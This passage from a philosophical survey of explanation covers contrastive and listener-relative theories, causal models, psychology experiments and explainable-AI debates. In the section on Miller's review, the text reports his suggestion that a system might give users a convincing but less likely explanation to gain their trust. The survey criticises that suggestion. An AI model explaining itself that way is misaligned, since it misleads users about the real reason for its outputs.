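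The Relevance Thesis may be harder to give up. In *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have To Be?*, Nickel (2008) argues that our talk about explanation must be somewhat context-sensitive if theories of explanation are limited to one domain, as causal theories are, or if no general theory is possible. If Nickel is right, someone who rejects all such context-sensitivity needs a single account that covers every domain.

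Defenders of contrasts can give up the Contrastivity Thesis with less change to their views. Lipton, for example, could say that "because she stole the bicycle" is true whatever the foil, but answers only some of the questions we might ask about the arrest. Van Fraassen would have to change more, because he thinks that context helps to determine what a "because" statement means.

### Gijsbers's reconciliation

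Gijsbers thinks part of the dispute comes from overlooking his distinction between a choice among mutually exclusive outcomes and a pair of questions like the one about Smith and Jones. He calls such a pair a contrast of parallels because the two cases have the same possible outcomes but different actual ones.

This distinction helps to explain why Carroll and Lipton disagreed. Many of Carroll's examples were contrasts of parallels, which split into separate questions, but he applied the same analysis to choices between plays, where it fails. Lipton saw that it fails for the plays, but treated Smith and Jones as the same kind of case as the plays. In his 2011 thesis, Gijsbers concluded that every explanation is contrastive, since the bare opposite of the fact can always serve as the foil.

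Ruben had already called adding such a foil a "tedious pleonasm". Michael Strevens also argued against it in *Depth* (2008). As Shan summarises his argument, explaining why P rather than not-P requires us to explain why not-P did not happen, whereas explaining P doesn't. This is not decisive, since for not-P not to happen seems to be just for P to happen. But that also suggests that the foil adds nothing.

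Another example, from Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick, is a sample of copper that burns green. They claim that we can wonder why it burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. The obvious reply is that we are contrasting green with other colours in general, even if we have no particular colour in mind.

By 2018, Gijsbers thought that neither side should win the debate. He now accepted that there are non-contrastive explananda, but held that a full explanation of one must cover every factor that made a difference to it. He saw the answer to a contrastive question as a fragment of this explanation, because it covers only some of those factors. All the fragments together would make up the full explanation.

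In practice, nobody can give a complete explanation of an event. Suppose you see your colleague Peter fall past your third-floor window. Someone explains that a second ago he was falling past the fifth floor, and that nothing was in the way to stop him. Given the laws of motion, this guarantees what you saw, but it doesn't tell you why he is falling rather than safely inside. Even that narrower question has no obvious complete answer, because we could keep adding facts about Peter's life and the people around him. Since people give only partial answers to questions with or without a contrast, Gijsbers concludes that the two sides disagree only about which answers should be called explanations.

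Shan doubts that the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanation is still useful if Gijsbers is right. If nobody ever gives a full explanation, there are no actual examples of non-contrastive explanation. And if real explanations involve several contrasts at once, in the answer as well as the question, then "why P rather than Q?" is too simple a model of contrastive explanation. Shan suggests that we may need a theory of explanatory relativity that doesn't use contrasts.

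Salmon's urn creates another difficulty. On Sober's condition, the urn does not explain why the ball was green rather than red, and if the draw was truly random, perhaps nothing else does either. In that case, even someone who knew everything could not give a full explanation that answered every contrast. Gijsbers could reply that a full explanation includes only the factors that made a difference, but it would then leave some contrasts unexplained, and we would still need foils to say which ones.

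Defenders of contrasts can also make the more modest claim that we can analyse every explanandum as contrastive and that this is more fruitful than the alternative. Shan attributes this view to Ylikoski. In Shan's example of a plain question, a climate scientist asks why the sea temperature is rising and has no interest in why it is rising rather than not. An answer to this question might explain why the sea is warming rather than cooling but not why it is warming this fast rather than half as fast. The scientist may not have had either foil in mind, but needs both to say what the answer leaves out.

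## The view that an explanation is a reply to a particular listener

Alice comes home from a work trip with a tan. When her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, she replies, "I was just in Rome!" This is a good answer if Bob can infer the rest, for example that it was sunny there and she spent time outside. It's a bad answer if he has heard that it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew where she had been. In all three cases Bob wants to know why Alice is tanned rather than as pale as when she left, so the foil is the same and only his knowledge differs.

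*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* adapts this example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed in 1980 that explanations depend on what the listener knows. Gärdenfors thought that a fact needs explaining when it surprises someone, meaning that the person gave it a fairly low probability before learning it. Explaining the fact means supplying information that, combined with what the person knew at the time, would have made it less surprising.

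Suppose that Alice gets a tan if she is in Rome while it is sunny there or if she goes to a tanning salon, and not otherwise. Before Bob sees her, he thinks that her being in Rome, the sun shining there and her going to a salon are independent and each have a probability of 1/2. Five of the eight equally likely combinations produce a tan, so the probability of a tan is 5/8. Alice gets a tan in three of the four combinations in which she is in Rome, so learning that she was there raises the probability to 3/4. But if Bob knows that it rained in Rome, the probability is 1/2 whether or not she was there, because only the salon could have tanned her, and her answer that she was in Rome does nothing to reduce his surprise.

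The usual objection is that information can make a fact less surprising without explaining it. In an example from Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knows that the pills prevent pregnancy, but not that men can't become pregnant, would find this less surprising after hearing about the pills, even though the pills don't explain it. A theory that makes explanation relative to a listener has to give the right result even for a listener this ignorant. The tower and its shadow raise the same problem, because anyone who knows the length of the shadow won't be surprised by the height of the tower.

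### What people mention and what they believe

In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg quote the psychologist Denis Hilton's remark that in every explanation "someone explains something to someone". Hilton applied the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, describe his example of a train that crashes because of a bent rail and the train's speed and weight. If the listener knows about the speed and weight, the speaker should mention only the rail. Hilton thought this also explains why we tend to cite abnormal conditions, since a competent adult can take the normal ones for granted.

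Cheng and Novick think that such rules explain which factors people mention, but not which ones they regard as causes. They imagine a three-year-old who asks why the plants in her garden are healthy while the neighbour's are brown. Her mother says that she waters and fertilises hers more often, and adds that plants also need sunlight, though both gardens get the same amount. The child didn't know that plants need sunlight, but her mother doesn't think sunlight caused the difference. If a visiting friend asks the same question, the mother might say only that she is less conscientious than her neighbours about the local drought. She doesn't mention the extra water, although she believes it is why her plants are doing better.

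On Cheng and Novick's own account, people decide whether a factor is a cause by comparing how often the effect occurs with it and without it:

Δp = (proportion of cases with the factor in which the effect occurs) − (proportion of cases without the factor in which it occurs)

They make this comparison over a "focal set" of events, which the context determines. Someone who asks what caused a forest fire wants to know how this occasion differed from others in the forest. If fires break out on one in ten days with lightning and one in a thousand days without it, Δp for lightning is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, so lightning is a cause. We can't calculate Δp for oxygen, because there are no days without it. But oxygen does make a difference in other sets of events, so people treat it as a background condition, which Cheng and Novick call an enabling condition.

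The focal set works much like a contrast class, so this account is similar to the view that contrasts select among real causes, but in psychological form. Cheng and Novick designed two experiments to compare it with Hilton's view and with the simpler idea that people treat whatever is abnormal as the cause. They also argue against the simpler idea by pointing out that we readily say sunlight causes skin cancer, although sunlight is common and skin cancer is rare.

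### Structural causal models and actual causes

Computer scientists and philosophers have since combined Gärdenfors's idea with a formal theory of causes. The theory uses structural causal models, which have four parts:

- variables whose values come from outside the model;
- variables whose values the model determines;
- an equation for each of the latter, which says how it depends on other variables;
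- a probability for each combination of outside values.

In the model of Alice's tan, the main equation is Tan = (Rome and Sun) or Salon. To work out what would happen if someone intervened on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. For example, we can set Rome to "no" and see whether Alice still gets a tan.

An actual cause is an event that contributed to a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened without it. If Alice got a tan after going to sunny Rome and not to a tanning salon, the trip passes the test, because otherwise she would still be pale. But if she did both, neither the trip nor the salon visit passes, since each was enough on its own. Most recent theories therefore let us suppose that some other factors were different when we apply the test. If Alice had not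 gone to Rome, the salon visit would have made the difference, so it counts as an actual cause, and the trip counts for the same reason.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these ideas to define explanation in 2005. They represent what a listener knows as the set of situations that he considers possible, where a situation is a causal model together with a background setting, meaning the values of its outside variables. On their definition, as Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, present it, a statement explains a fact to a listener if and only if it meets four conditions:

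- Known fact: the fact is true in every situation that the listener considers possible.
- Causation: in every one of those situations in which the statement is true, what it describes is an actual cause of the fact.
- Minimality: no smaller part of the statement would meet the causation condition by itself.
- Novelty: the statement is false in at least one of those situations, so the listener doesn't already know it.

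The causation condition rules out the birth control pills as an explanation, because they did not cause the man's failure to become pregnant. But it also rules out "I was in Rome" if Bob doesn't know what the weather was like. He considers it possible that Alice was in Rome in the rain and got her tan from a salon, and in that situation being in Rome did not cause her tan.

Halpern and Pearl can still give her answer partial credit. They measure how good an explanation is by the probability that it meets the definition, given that it is true. If Bob thinks that the five situations with a tan are equally likely, "I was in Rome" scores 2/3, because Rome was a cause in two of the three situations in which she went there. "I went to a salon" scores 1, since it would be a cause whenever it was true. (Computer scientists have extended the definition to questions with an explicit foil.)

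### Two listeners and a speaker

In 2025, Harding and colleagues proposed a different account, which they develop further in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They keep the condition that the listener must know the fact, but drop the other three and try to derive what is useful in them from how people converse. They use the rational speech acts framework, a theory from linguistics and psychology that models a conversation as people reasoning about one another.

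The starting point is a literal listener, L0, who simply believes what he hears. If s is a situation and m is the speaker's message, his new probabilities are

P_L0(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) × [1 if m is true in s, otherwise 0].

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener rules out the situations in which the message is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. A message of the form "because X" is true in a situation only if X is an actual cause of the fact in that situation.

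The table applies this to the five situations in which Alice has a tan.

| In Rome? | Sunny there? | Salon? | Fits "she was in Rome"? | Fits "because she was in Rome"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the five situations are equally likely, the probability that it was sunny is 3/5 before Alice answers. The statement that she was in Rome would by itself leave three situations, two of them sunny, and raise the probability to 2/3. "Because she was in Rome" also rules out the rainy trip, since being in Rome can't give anyone a tan without sun. Both remaining situations are sunny, so the probability rises to 1, and Bob learns about the weather although Alice never mentioned it.

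He learns less about the salon. The probability that Alice went to one falls from 4/5 to 2/3 if he hears only that she was in Rome, and to 1/2 if he hears "because". Many listeners would conclude that she probably didn't go to a salon, since she would otherwise have said so. A literal listener can't draw this conclusion, because it depends on why Alice chose her words.

The account therefore adds a speaker, who wants to help the listener make a decision. Each action a that he could take has a reward R(a, s), which depends on the situation. The listener tends to choose actions with a high expected reward:

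π_L0(a | m) ∝ exp(β_L × Σ_s P_L0(s | m) R(a, s))

Here π_L0 is the probability that he chooses the action, and β_L measures how reliably he chooses the best one. If β_L is infinite, he always does. The speaker knows the true situation, so she can work out how much reward each message would bring him, and she tends to choose the most useful message after subtracting the effort of producing and understanding it:

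U_S(m, s) = Σ_a π_L0(a | m) R(a, s)

P_S(m | s) ∝ exp(β_S × [U_S(m, s) − Cost(m)])

Finally, a pragmatic listener, L, asks in which situations such a speaker would have chosen this message:

P_L(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) × P_S(m | s)

An explanation is good to the extent that it improves his decision, compared with what he would have done without it:

Goodness(m, s) = Σ_a π_L(a | m) R(a, s) − Σ_a π_Prior(a) R(a, s)

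The difference between the two listeners matters in another example. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross because Bob forgot his birthday. He thinks this is as likely as not. Bob gets a reward of 1 if he apologises for the right things and −1 otherwise. While Charlie is out of the room, Alice has time to name only one cause, and she says, "Because you were late."

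A literal listener learns nothing from this. But if the birthday had been a cause, Alice would have mentioned it, since that would have told Bob to apologise for both. A pragmatic listener therefore concludes that Charlie doesn't mind about the birthday. If Bob always picks the action with the highest expected reward and breaks ties at random, his expected reward rises from 0 to 1. The answer is a good one even though Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause.

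### Deriving the virtues of a good explanation

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* tries to derive five of the virtues that philosophers have proposed make one explanation better than another. Good explanations suit the listener's interests and background knowledge, cite relationships that hold under many conditions, leave out what is unnecessary, and describe causes at the right level of detail.

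In the example for interests, a thatched house near Bob's burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether the fire depended on the thatch alone, the drought alone, both together or either one. He thinks these four possibilities are equally likely. His own roof is thatched, and he wants to replace it only if thatch contributes to fires. In fact, the fire depended on both together. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one possibility, so they are equally informative, but only the answer about thatch lets Bob decide whether to replace his roof.

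The numbers in the example don't fully support this. Replacing the roof has a reward of 0, while keeping it has a reward of 1 if thatch is harmless and −1 if it isn't. Before Alice says anything, keeping the roof has an expected reward of −1/2, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace it whichever answer she gave. Her choice of answer matters only if he sometimes chooses badly. Raising the reward for keeping a harmless roof to 4 would fix this, because Bob would then keep the roof unless he heard that the thatch was a cause.

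The same fire is a counterexample to the novelty condition. "Because the roof was thatched" seems a good answer even though Bob already knew the roof was thatched. Halpern and Pearl could reply that the real explanation is the implied information that thatch can cause fires, which is new to him. Harding and colleagues consider this reply but think it leaves the minimality condition without a clear purpose. People usually prefer to hear about causes they don't know, and the account predicts this because such answers are usually more useful. If Bob were also thinking of moving to a wetter area and already knew drought was a cause, it would be better to tell him about the thatch.

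Minimality also depends on the listener's needs. Suppose Bob asks Alice why his milk is gone. His two other flatmates both drank some, and either could have emptied the carton alone. If Bob wants to confront everyone responsible, Alice should name both, unless the extra words took her more effort than they were worth to Bob. On this account, the preference for short explanations can give way to other needs, whereas Halpern and Pearl treat minimality as a strict rule.

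An explanation's level of detail can mislead a listener. If a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target, "because it's scarlet" is a true explanation. But a pragmatic listener would expect the speaker to say "red" if the pigeon also pecked at other reds, and so would wrongly conclude that it ignores them.

This account also avoids Kitcher and Salmon's objection that van Fraassen lets anything explain anything. The physician, the barrister and the town planner explain the same road death differently, but they all cite parts of one causal model, and their audiences' decisions determine which part is most useful. The position of the stars can't explain the death to any audience because it isn't in the model.

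The formulas contain no foil, since the listener's decision serves much of the same purpose. Bob hopes his own house will survive, so his question about the fire amounts to asking why the other house burned down rather than surviving. But two people with the same foil may face different decisions and so need different answers.

### What listeners infer from the cause a speaker cites

If listeners reason about a speaker's choice of words, they should learn things she doesn't state. Kirfel and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the communication-first account, tested this. In their example, a flatmate says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You know she had to pass both anatomy and physiology, and that she was weak in one of them. Most people would guess that her weak subject was anatomy.

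This guess is based on a pattern found in earlier experiments. People tend to cite the abnormal cause, which may be unlikely or against the rules, when an outcome needs two causes, and the normal one when either would have been enough.

Kirfel and colleagues showed participants one of two kinds of animation. In one, two balls roll towards a third, and each has to pass a blocker that lets balls through either 80% or 20% of the time. Both get through, and as a result the third ball goes through a gate. In the other, two employees share an office with a motion detector, and their boss has told one of them to stay away that morning. Both come in, and as a result the detector goes off.

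In the first experiment, 154 of 210 recruits passed the comprehension checks. Some learned that the outcome needed both causes, and others that either was enough. They chose the abnormal cause as the better explanation 89% of the time when both were needed, but only 32% of the time when either was enough. They then read that someone else had watched a similar scene and cited one of the causes, and they judged whether it was the abnormal one. On a scale from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal), the average answer was 85 when both causes were needed and 41 when either was enough.

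The second experiment, with 143 of 213 recruits, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether both causes had been needed. On a scale where 100 meant "definitely both", their answers averaged 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

These answers are close to what Bayes' rule predicts if listeners know how people usually choose. In this experiment, participants themselves chose the abnormal cause 87% of the time when both causes were needed and 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, the probability that both causes were needed, given that Ben cites the abnormal one, is

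0.87 × 0.5 / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725.

If Ben cites the normal cause, it is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues give this second figure as 0.275, but that is the probability that either cause was enough when he cites the abnormal one. So participants drew a conclusion from the normal cause that was in the right direction but weaker than Bayes' rule supports.

Participants also seem to have assumed that Ben chose explanations as they did. The 80 people who switched from the abnormal cause to the normal one when either was enough on its own drew much stronger conclusions than the 60 who chose the same kind of cause throughout. Listeners would probably learn less outside the laboratory, because in the experiment Ben had to cite exactly one of two causes and participants only had to decide between two possible scenes.

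These results show that listeners make use of speakers' habits, but not why speakers have those habits. Kirfel and colleagues point out that people could communicate just as well if everyone had the opposite preferences. One possible reason is that speakers cite the cause that would be most useful to change. Suppose one ball has a 20% chance of getting through and the other an 80% chance. If the outcome needs both balls, the unlikely ball matters more, because letting it through rather than stopping it raises the probability of the outcome from 0 to 0.8, compared with 0 to 0.2 for the likely ball. If either ball is enough, the likely ball matters more, because letting it through raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, compared with 0.8 to 1 for the unlikely ball.

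Harding and colleagues build this into their account for when the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. The speaker imagines the listener playing a "manipulation game", in which he chooses one variable to change and his score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome. The scores for the two balls are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the differences above. The account also uses this game to derive the preference for relationships that hold under many conditions, because they give the listener control in more of the situations he might face.

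The game predicts which cause people prefer, but not how strongly. The better ball has the same advantage in both arrangements, yet participants preferred the abnormal cause more strongly when both were needed than they preferred the normal one when either was enough. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that speakers also like to mention unexpected events, which the listener may not know about. This favours the abnormal cause in both arrangements, so it strengthens the predicted preference when both causes are needed and weakens it when either is enough.

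### Whether there are explanatory facts without a listener

Strevens thinks philosophers should look past the conventions of communication to the explanatory facts, which he takes to exist whether or not anyone asks about them. In a passage from *Depth* that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* quotes as the opposing view, he says that a philosopher may study these conventions just as an astronomer studies the distortion caused by the atmosphere, in order to see the stars more clearly.

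Harding and colleagues already accept some facts of this kind, since whether Rome was a cause of Alice's tan doesn't depend on what Bob knows. Strevens could say that these are the explanatory facts, and that the rest of the account is only about how to report them. The reply is that an event has far too many actual causes for these facts to determine which explanations are good. A theory of explanation should account for why we judge some explanations better than others, and these judgements seem to depend on what an explanation does for the listener.

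The pigeon example is a better case for Strevens. If the shop sells only scarlet targets, "because it's scarlet" may be just as useful to Bob as "because it's red". Strevens could still object that the redness made the difference and the exact shade didn't, regardless of what Bob can buy. Harding and colleagues accept that for listeners with unusual beliefs or interests, the best explanation may lack some of the standard virtues. Anyone who thinks "red" is the better explanation for every listener will see this as a reason to reject their account.

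A more serious difficulty is that the formulas for the speaker and for goodness count only the listener's reward, so a false answer would score well if it happened to lead him to the right decision. Such an answer might be helpful, but it would hardly be a good explanation. A rule that the speaker must tell the truth would be easy to add, but it would be an extra requirement that doesn't follow from the usefulness of explanations.

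People also look for explanations when they have no listener, as when a scientist works alone. Harding and colleagues propose that she is trying to be able to answer a "why" question from a hypothetical listener, presumably one with goals like hers. But if the listener is imaginary and shares her goals, it isn't clear what the idea of a conversation adds to the account. The account then seems closer to Wayne's view that standards of explanation depend on the aims of a scientific community.

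## Whether AI explanations should follow the way people explain

Suppose a program labels a small animal in a photograph "beetle", and a user asks why. The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks the program should answer roughly as a person would. His review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), covers more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. In it, he complains that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

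Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, checked this complaint against the reading list for a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers on the list that were about explainable AI, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one used such research to design its method. Only four used data on human behaviour to evaluate their results. Miller and colleagues compare the field to software companies where programmers design products for themselves instead of their customers. But the list was short, and researchers can take users seriously without citing such work. One paper with no such citations came from researchers who had run their own experiments on how people judge explanations.

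### What the findings ask of a program

Miller's four main conclusions are that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, select a few causes out of many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and explain things as part of a conversation.

To answer a contrastive question, the program has to compare two labels. In Miller's simplified list of features, a beetle has six legs, two eyes and two wings, a spider has eight legs, and a fly has six legs, five eyes and two wings. The number of legs explains why the program chose "beetle" rather than "spider". To explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", the program would have to mention the eyes, because both have six legs. The user wants to know the difference between the two labels, not everything about each. The program may also have to find out which other label, or foil, the user has in mind. Miller suggests asking,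 or guessing from what the user is likely to find abnormal. A user who names a foil also reveals which part of the program he doesn't understand.

People expect one or two causes rather than all of them, so the program also needs a way to choose which causes to give. Miller thinks much work in explainable AI stops at causal attribution, which means finding the causes. If a program shows an ordinary user its whole chain of causes, the user might be able to work out an explanation, but the program hasn't given one.

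The finding about probabilities is harder to apply. Miller accepts that truth and likelihood matter, but says that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying without a causal explanation. In his invented dialogue, a user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The program replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". This pattern is only a correlation as a fact about spiders, but it is a cause of the program's answer, because the program learned its rule from those labels. A designer who left out statistics because users dislike them might leave out the real reason for the output.

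If explanation is a kind of conversation, a single chart is rarely enough. The program has to keep a record of what it has already told the user, estimate what the user knows and answer follow-up questions.

### What studies of people can show about machines

This research is good evidence about audiences. If most people can't follow a long causal chain, a designer has a reason to avoid long chains, whether the explanation is of a car engine or a neural network. But the evidence is less uniform than Miller sometimes suggests. He writes that people request only contrastive explanations, yet his review describes Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people who are merely curious often ask about plain facts.

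Research on how people explain things can't show whether a statement about a machine is true. Miller cites an argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect them to explain themselves in the terms we use for human behaviour. People may well expect this, but if a program has no intentions, an explanation that mentions its intentions will misdescribe the program even though it meets their expectation.

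People also do not always explain things as they should. Miller himself says that people select causes in a biased way. Miller and colleagues report experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred simple explanations to more probable ones. Suppose a diagnostic program calculates that a patient is more likely to have two common illnesses than one rare one. The program should not name the rare illness just because many people may find a single illness more convincing.

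Miller and colleagues make a similar jump when they advise researchers to drop Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive model because it is no longer considered a valid model of human explanation. This is a good reason not to use it to predict what will satisfy users. But the model was a standard for scientific explanations, and a standard can be right even if few people's explanations meet it. The example of the tower and its shadow is a better argument against the model.

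Miller's most controversial suggestion is that, if the aim is to make users trust a system, it may sometimes be better to give them a less likely explanation that convinces them than the true cause. He recognises that the system and the user would then have different goals. His own definitions also count against the suggestion, because under them a convincing story about the wrong cause is at best a justification, not an explanation. He defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it.

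### Simplified models and the answers people want

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, use Miller's review to criticise the most common methods in the field. These methods approximate a complex system with a simpler one, for example by giving each input a single weight that represents its importance. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows a model's limits can use it safely, but a person refused a loan by an AI system usually doesn't know the limits of the approximation used to explain the decision. She wants to know whether the decision was fair or what she could do to change it.

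They adapt an example from Miller to show what a single weight for a feature leaves out. Suppose you think an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you hear that it has three wings, you will probably assume it lost one and still think it is a bee. If you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. The importance of the wings therefore depends on how much their number changes.

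Such importance weights also depend on a contrast. To measure how much a salary contributed to a loan decision, we have to compare it with some other salary, and it isn't clear which one to choose. If a method for explaining image classifications compares each part of an image with plain grey, the grey parts seem to have no effect. If it compares the image with a blurred copy, colour seems not to matter. People who read these weights often don't know which foil was used.

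Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer explanations that tell a person how her data would have had to differ for her to get a different result. A program can compute such an alternative exactly, so the explanation doesn't depend on how good an approximation is. But the alternative may be irrelevant to her. If she suspects discrimination, hearing that she would have got the loan with a higher salary doesn't help much.

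They also want people to be able to question an explanation and argue with it, partly because whoever gives it may have an interest in the outcome. A bank could attribute a refusal to the applicant's postcode when the postcode is a proxy for her race. That answer could be contrastive, brief and suited to the listener, and still discourage her from challenging the decision. Following human habits therefore doesn't protect people from being misled, since humans also use explanations to mislead.

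### Whether the explanation matches the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of neural networks, start from the network rather than the listener. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour in the steps by which it computes an output, and that the researcher's job is to extract that explanation.

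They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match. The explanation must imply a pattern of activity sᵢ for each layer i, which we compare with the actual activity xᵢ. Suppose one network identifies beetles by counting legs and another by recognising the texture of their shells, and both label every test image correctly. "It has six legs" might predict the outputs of both networks, but it describes the workings of only the first.

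To find out whether a network represents the number of legs at all, we can use three tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt from a 2023 paper by Harding:

- Information: the activity in some part of the network correlates with the number of legs in the image.
- Use: if we remove this information, the network gets worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: if we insert the activity for an eight-legged animal while the network is processing a beetle, the network becomes more likely to treat the beetle as having eight legs.

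The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) summarises their conditions for a mechanistic explanation. Such an explanation has to be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes and make testable predictions. These conditions exclude some answers that users would find natural. When the user in Miller's dialogue asks why the program didn't label an eight-legged animal an octopus, the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. This is a good answer, but it cites a purpose instead of a mechanism.

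The audience still matters on this view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on which concepts a person already has and what she wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a network roughly can use a less detailed explanation than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. As in Lipton's view of causes, our interests determine which question we ask but not whether the answer is right.

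But human choices also affect what counts as a match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that we can interpret a network only at some level of precision, and relative to some way of measuring it. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler components, also assume that only a few components are active at a time and that they add together. Most people use a whole system, which may combine a network with search tools or other networks, so a faithful account of one network may not explain what the system did.

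### Whether people and machines share a situation

When Alice explained her tan by saying she had been in Rome, she relied on Bob to know about sunshine and holidays. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) doubt that language models share enough of our situation to explain themselves this way. In their view, people understand things by using them together. We see a hammer as a hammer because we have hammered nails and watched others do it, and this shared practice gives us common ground. They consider a system explainable to the extent that people can use it to check, coordinate and correct what is going on.

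They illustrate this with an imaginary clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic begins with a simple score:

score = 1 (abnormal heart tracing) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear cause outside the heart)

A patient needs at least 2 points to see the specialist that day. A nurse enters an abnormal tracing and an age over 65, which give 1.5 points. A blood test then shows raised troponin, a protein that enters the blood when the heart is damaged. The score rises to 2.5 and the patient qualifies. When a doctor asks why, the nurse mentions the tracing and the troponin. This explains why the patient qualifies rather than someone with neither problem. If the doctor wanted to know why the patient qualifies now but didn't before, only the troponin would explain it.

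Later, the clinic uses a chatbot, which recommends a same-day appointment and gives sensible medical reasons. The doctor asks what it would recommend if the troponin result were normal and nothing else changed. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound like the nurse's, but they don't imply anything the staff can check.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a rule with four inputs is bound to be easier to check than a system that can discuss any patient. The staff could also test the chatbot by changing one fact and running it again. Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to open-ended chat and don't rule out language models that give users something stable to edit and test. The score also lets the staff predict what a change will do, but it doesn't explain why being over 65 is worth half a point.

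Pafla and colleagues are also sceptical about looking inside the network. They think that the "features" and "circuits" researchers find there are often the researchers' own abstractions, which people then mistake for the model's concepts. The tests for representation partly address this concern, because they check whether the network uses the information, but researchers still have to choose which concepts to look for, such as legs.

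### Explanatory pragmatism

Pragmatists about AI explanation judge an explanation by what it helps people understand. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees with Mittelstadt and colleagues that many methods produce something like scientific models, but he considers this an advantage. An underground map gets the distances wrong and is easier to use as a result, as long as it shows the right lines, stations and connections. Similarly, he thinks a simplified model can give real understanding of a neural network even though parts of the model are false.

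Páez doesn't require explanations to be strictly true, because he thinks nobody can trace the decisions of a deep neural network to particular causal paths. If we insisted on true causal explanations, we wouldn't have any. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work on the assumption that he is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it is only a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, though they cite cases in which researchers have found such algorithms. Where researchers succeed, Páez's reason for relaxing the requirement no longer applies.

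But he thinks a simplified model must do more than please the user. It has to be as faithful to the original as possible and completely open about its limits. He also thinks users need to know more than which inputs tend to go with which outputs. Someone who knows only this is trusting the system like an oracle and can't tell whether the pattern will hold when new cases differ from old ones. He warns that methods of this kind are more likely to be tailored to users' expectations, which makes them prone to bias and oversimplification.

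Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define explainability only relative to an audience and a purpose. On their account, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences for a given purpose.

Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a program that a team in Beijing developed to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness. It was 88% accurate on patients outside its training data, and its developers called it interpretable, partly because it only adds up nine weighted inputs. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to scientists, who can compare the inputs with earlier research on the brain. But they treat deciding whether to use the program and reasoning about a particular patient as separate purposes, for which a doctor may need different information.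 They also mention a tool for detecting sepsis. Its users wanted to know what data it used and how its developers had validated it, but they didn't care what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same.

Even a simple and faithful explanation can fail to help. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a program that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using one simple rule about a group of pixels. If the pixels show a road that leads to the junction, we can see why the rule works and when it might stop working. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, we can't make sense of the rule. If they show a car park in another part of the city, we know which part of the images the program uses but not why it helps predict traffic jams.

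This definition faces the objection that Kitcher and Salmon raised against van Fraassen. Suppose the program predicts that a patient won't wake up, and his relatives, who believe in astrology, want only a coherent story about his illness. Nyrup and Robinson accept that information about the stars would then count as a good explanation. But they reply that people nearly always want their story to be true as well, and that medical ethics requires doctors to be truthful. They therefore treat truth as a purpose that explanations normally serve, not as part of the definition. The relatives can't change this just by being easy to satisfy, because the relevant purposes are those of whoever is discussing whether the system is explainable.

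This makes little difference as long as everyone wants the truth. It matters more when a company wants its customers to trust a system and the customers want grounds for a complaint. The definition leaves open whose purpose should come first. Nyrup and Robinson see this as an advantage, because people then have to argue openly about the ethical question rather than about the word "explanation".

### Language models' accounts of their own answers

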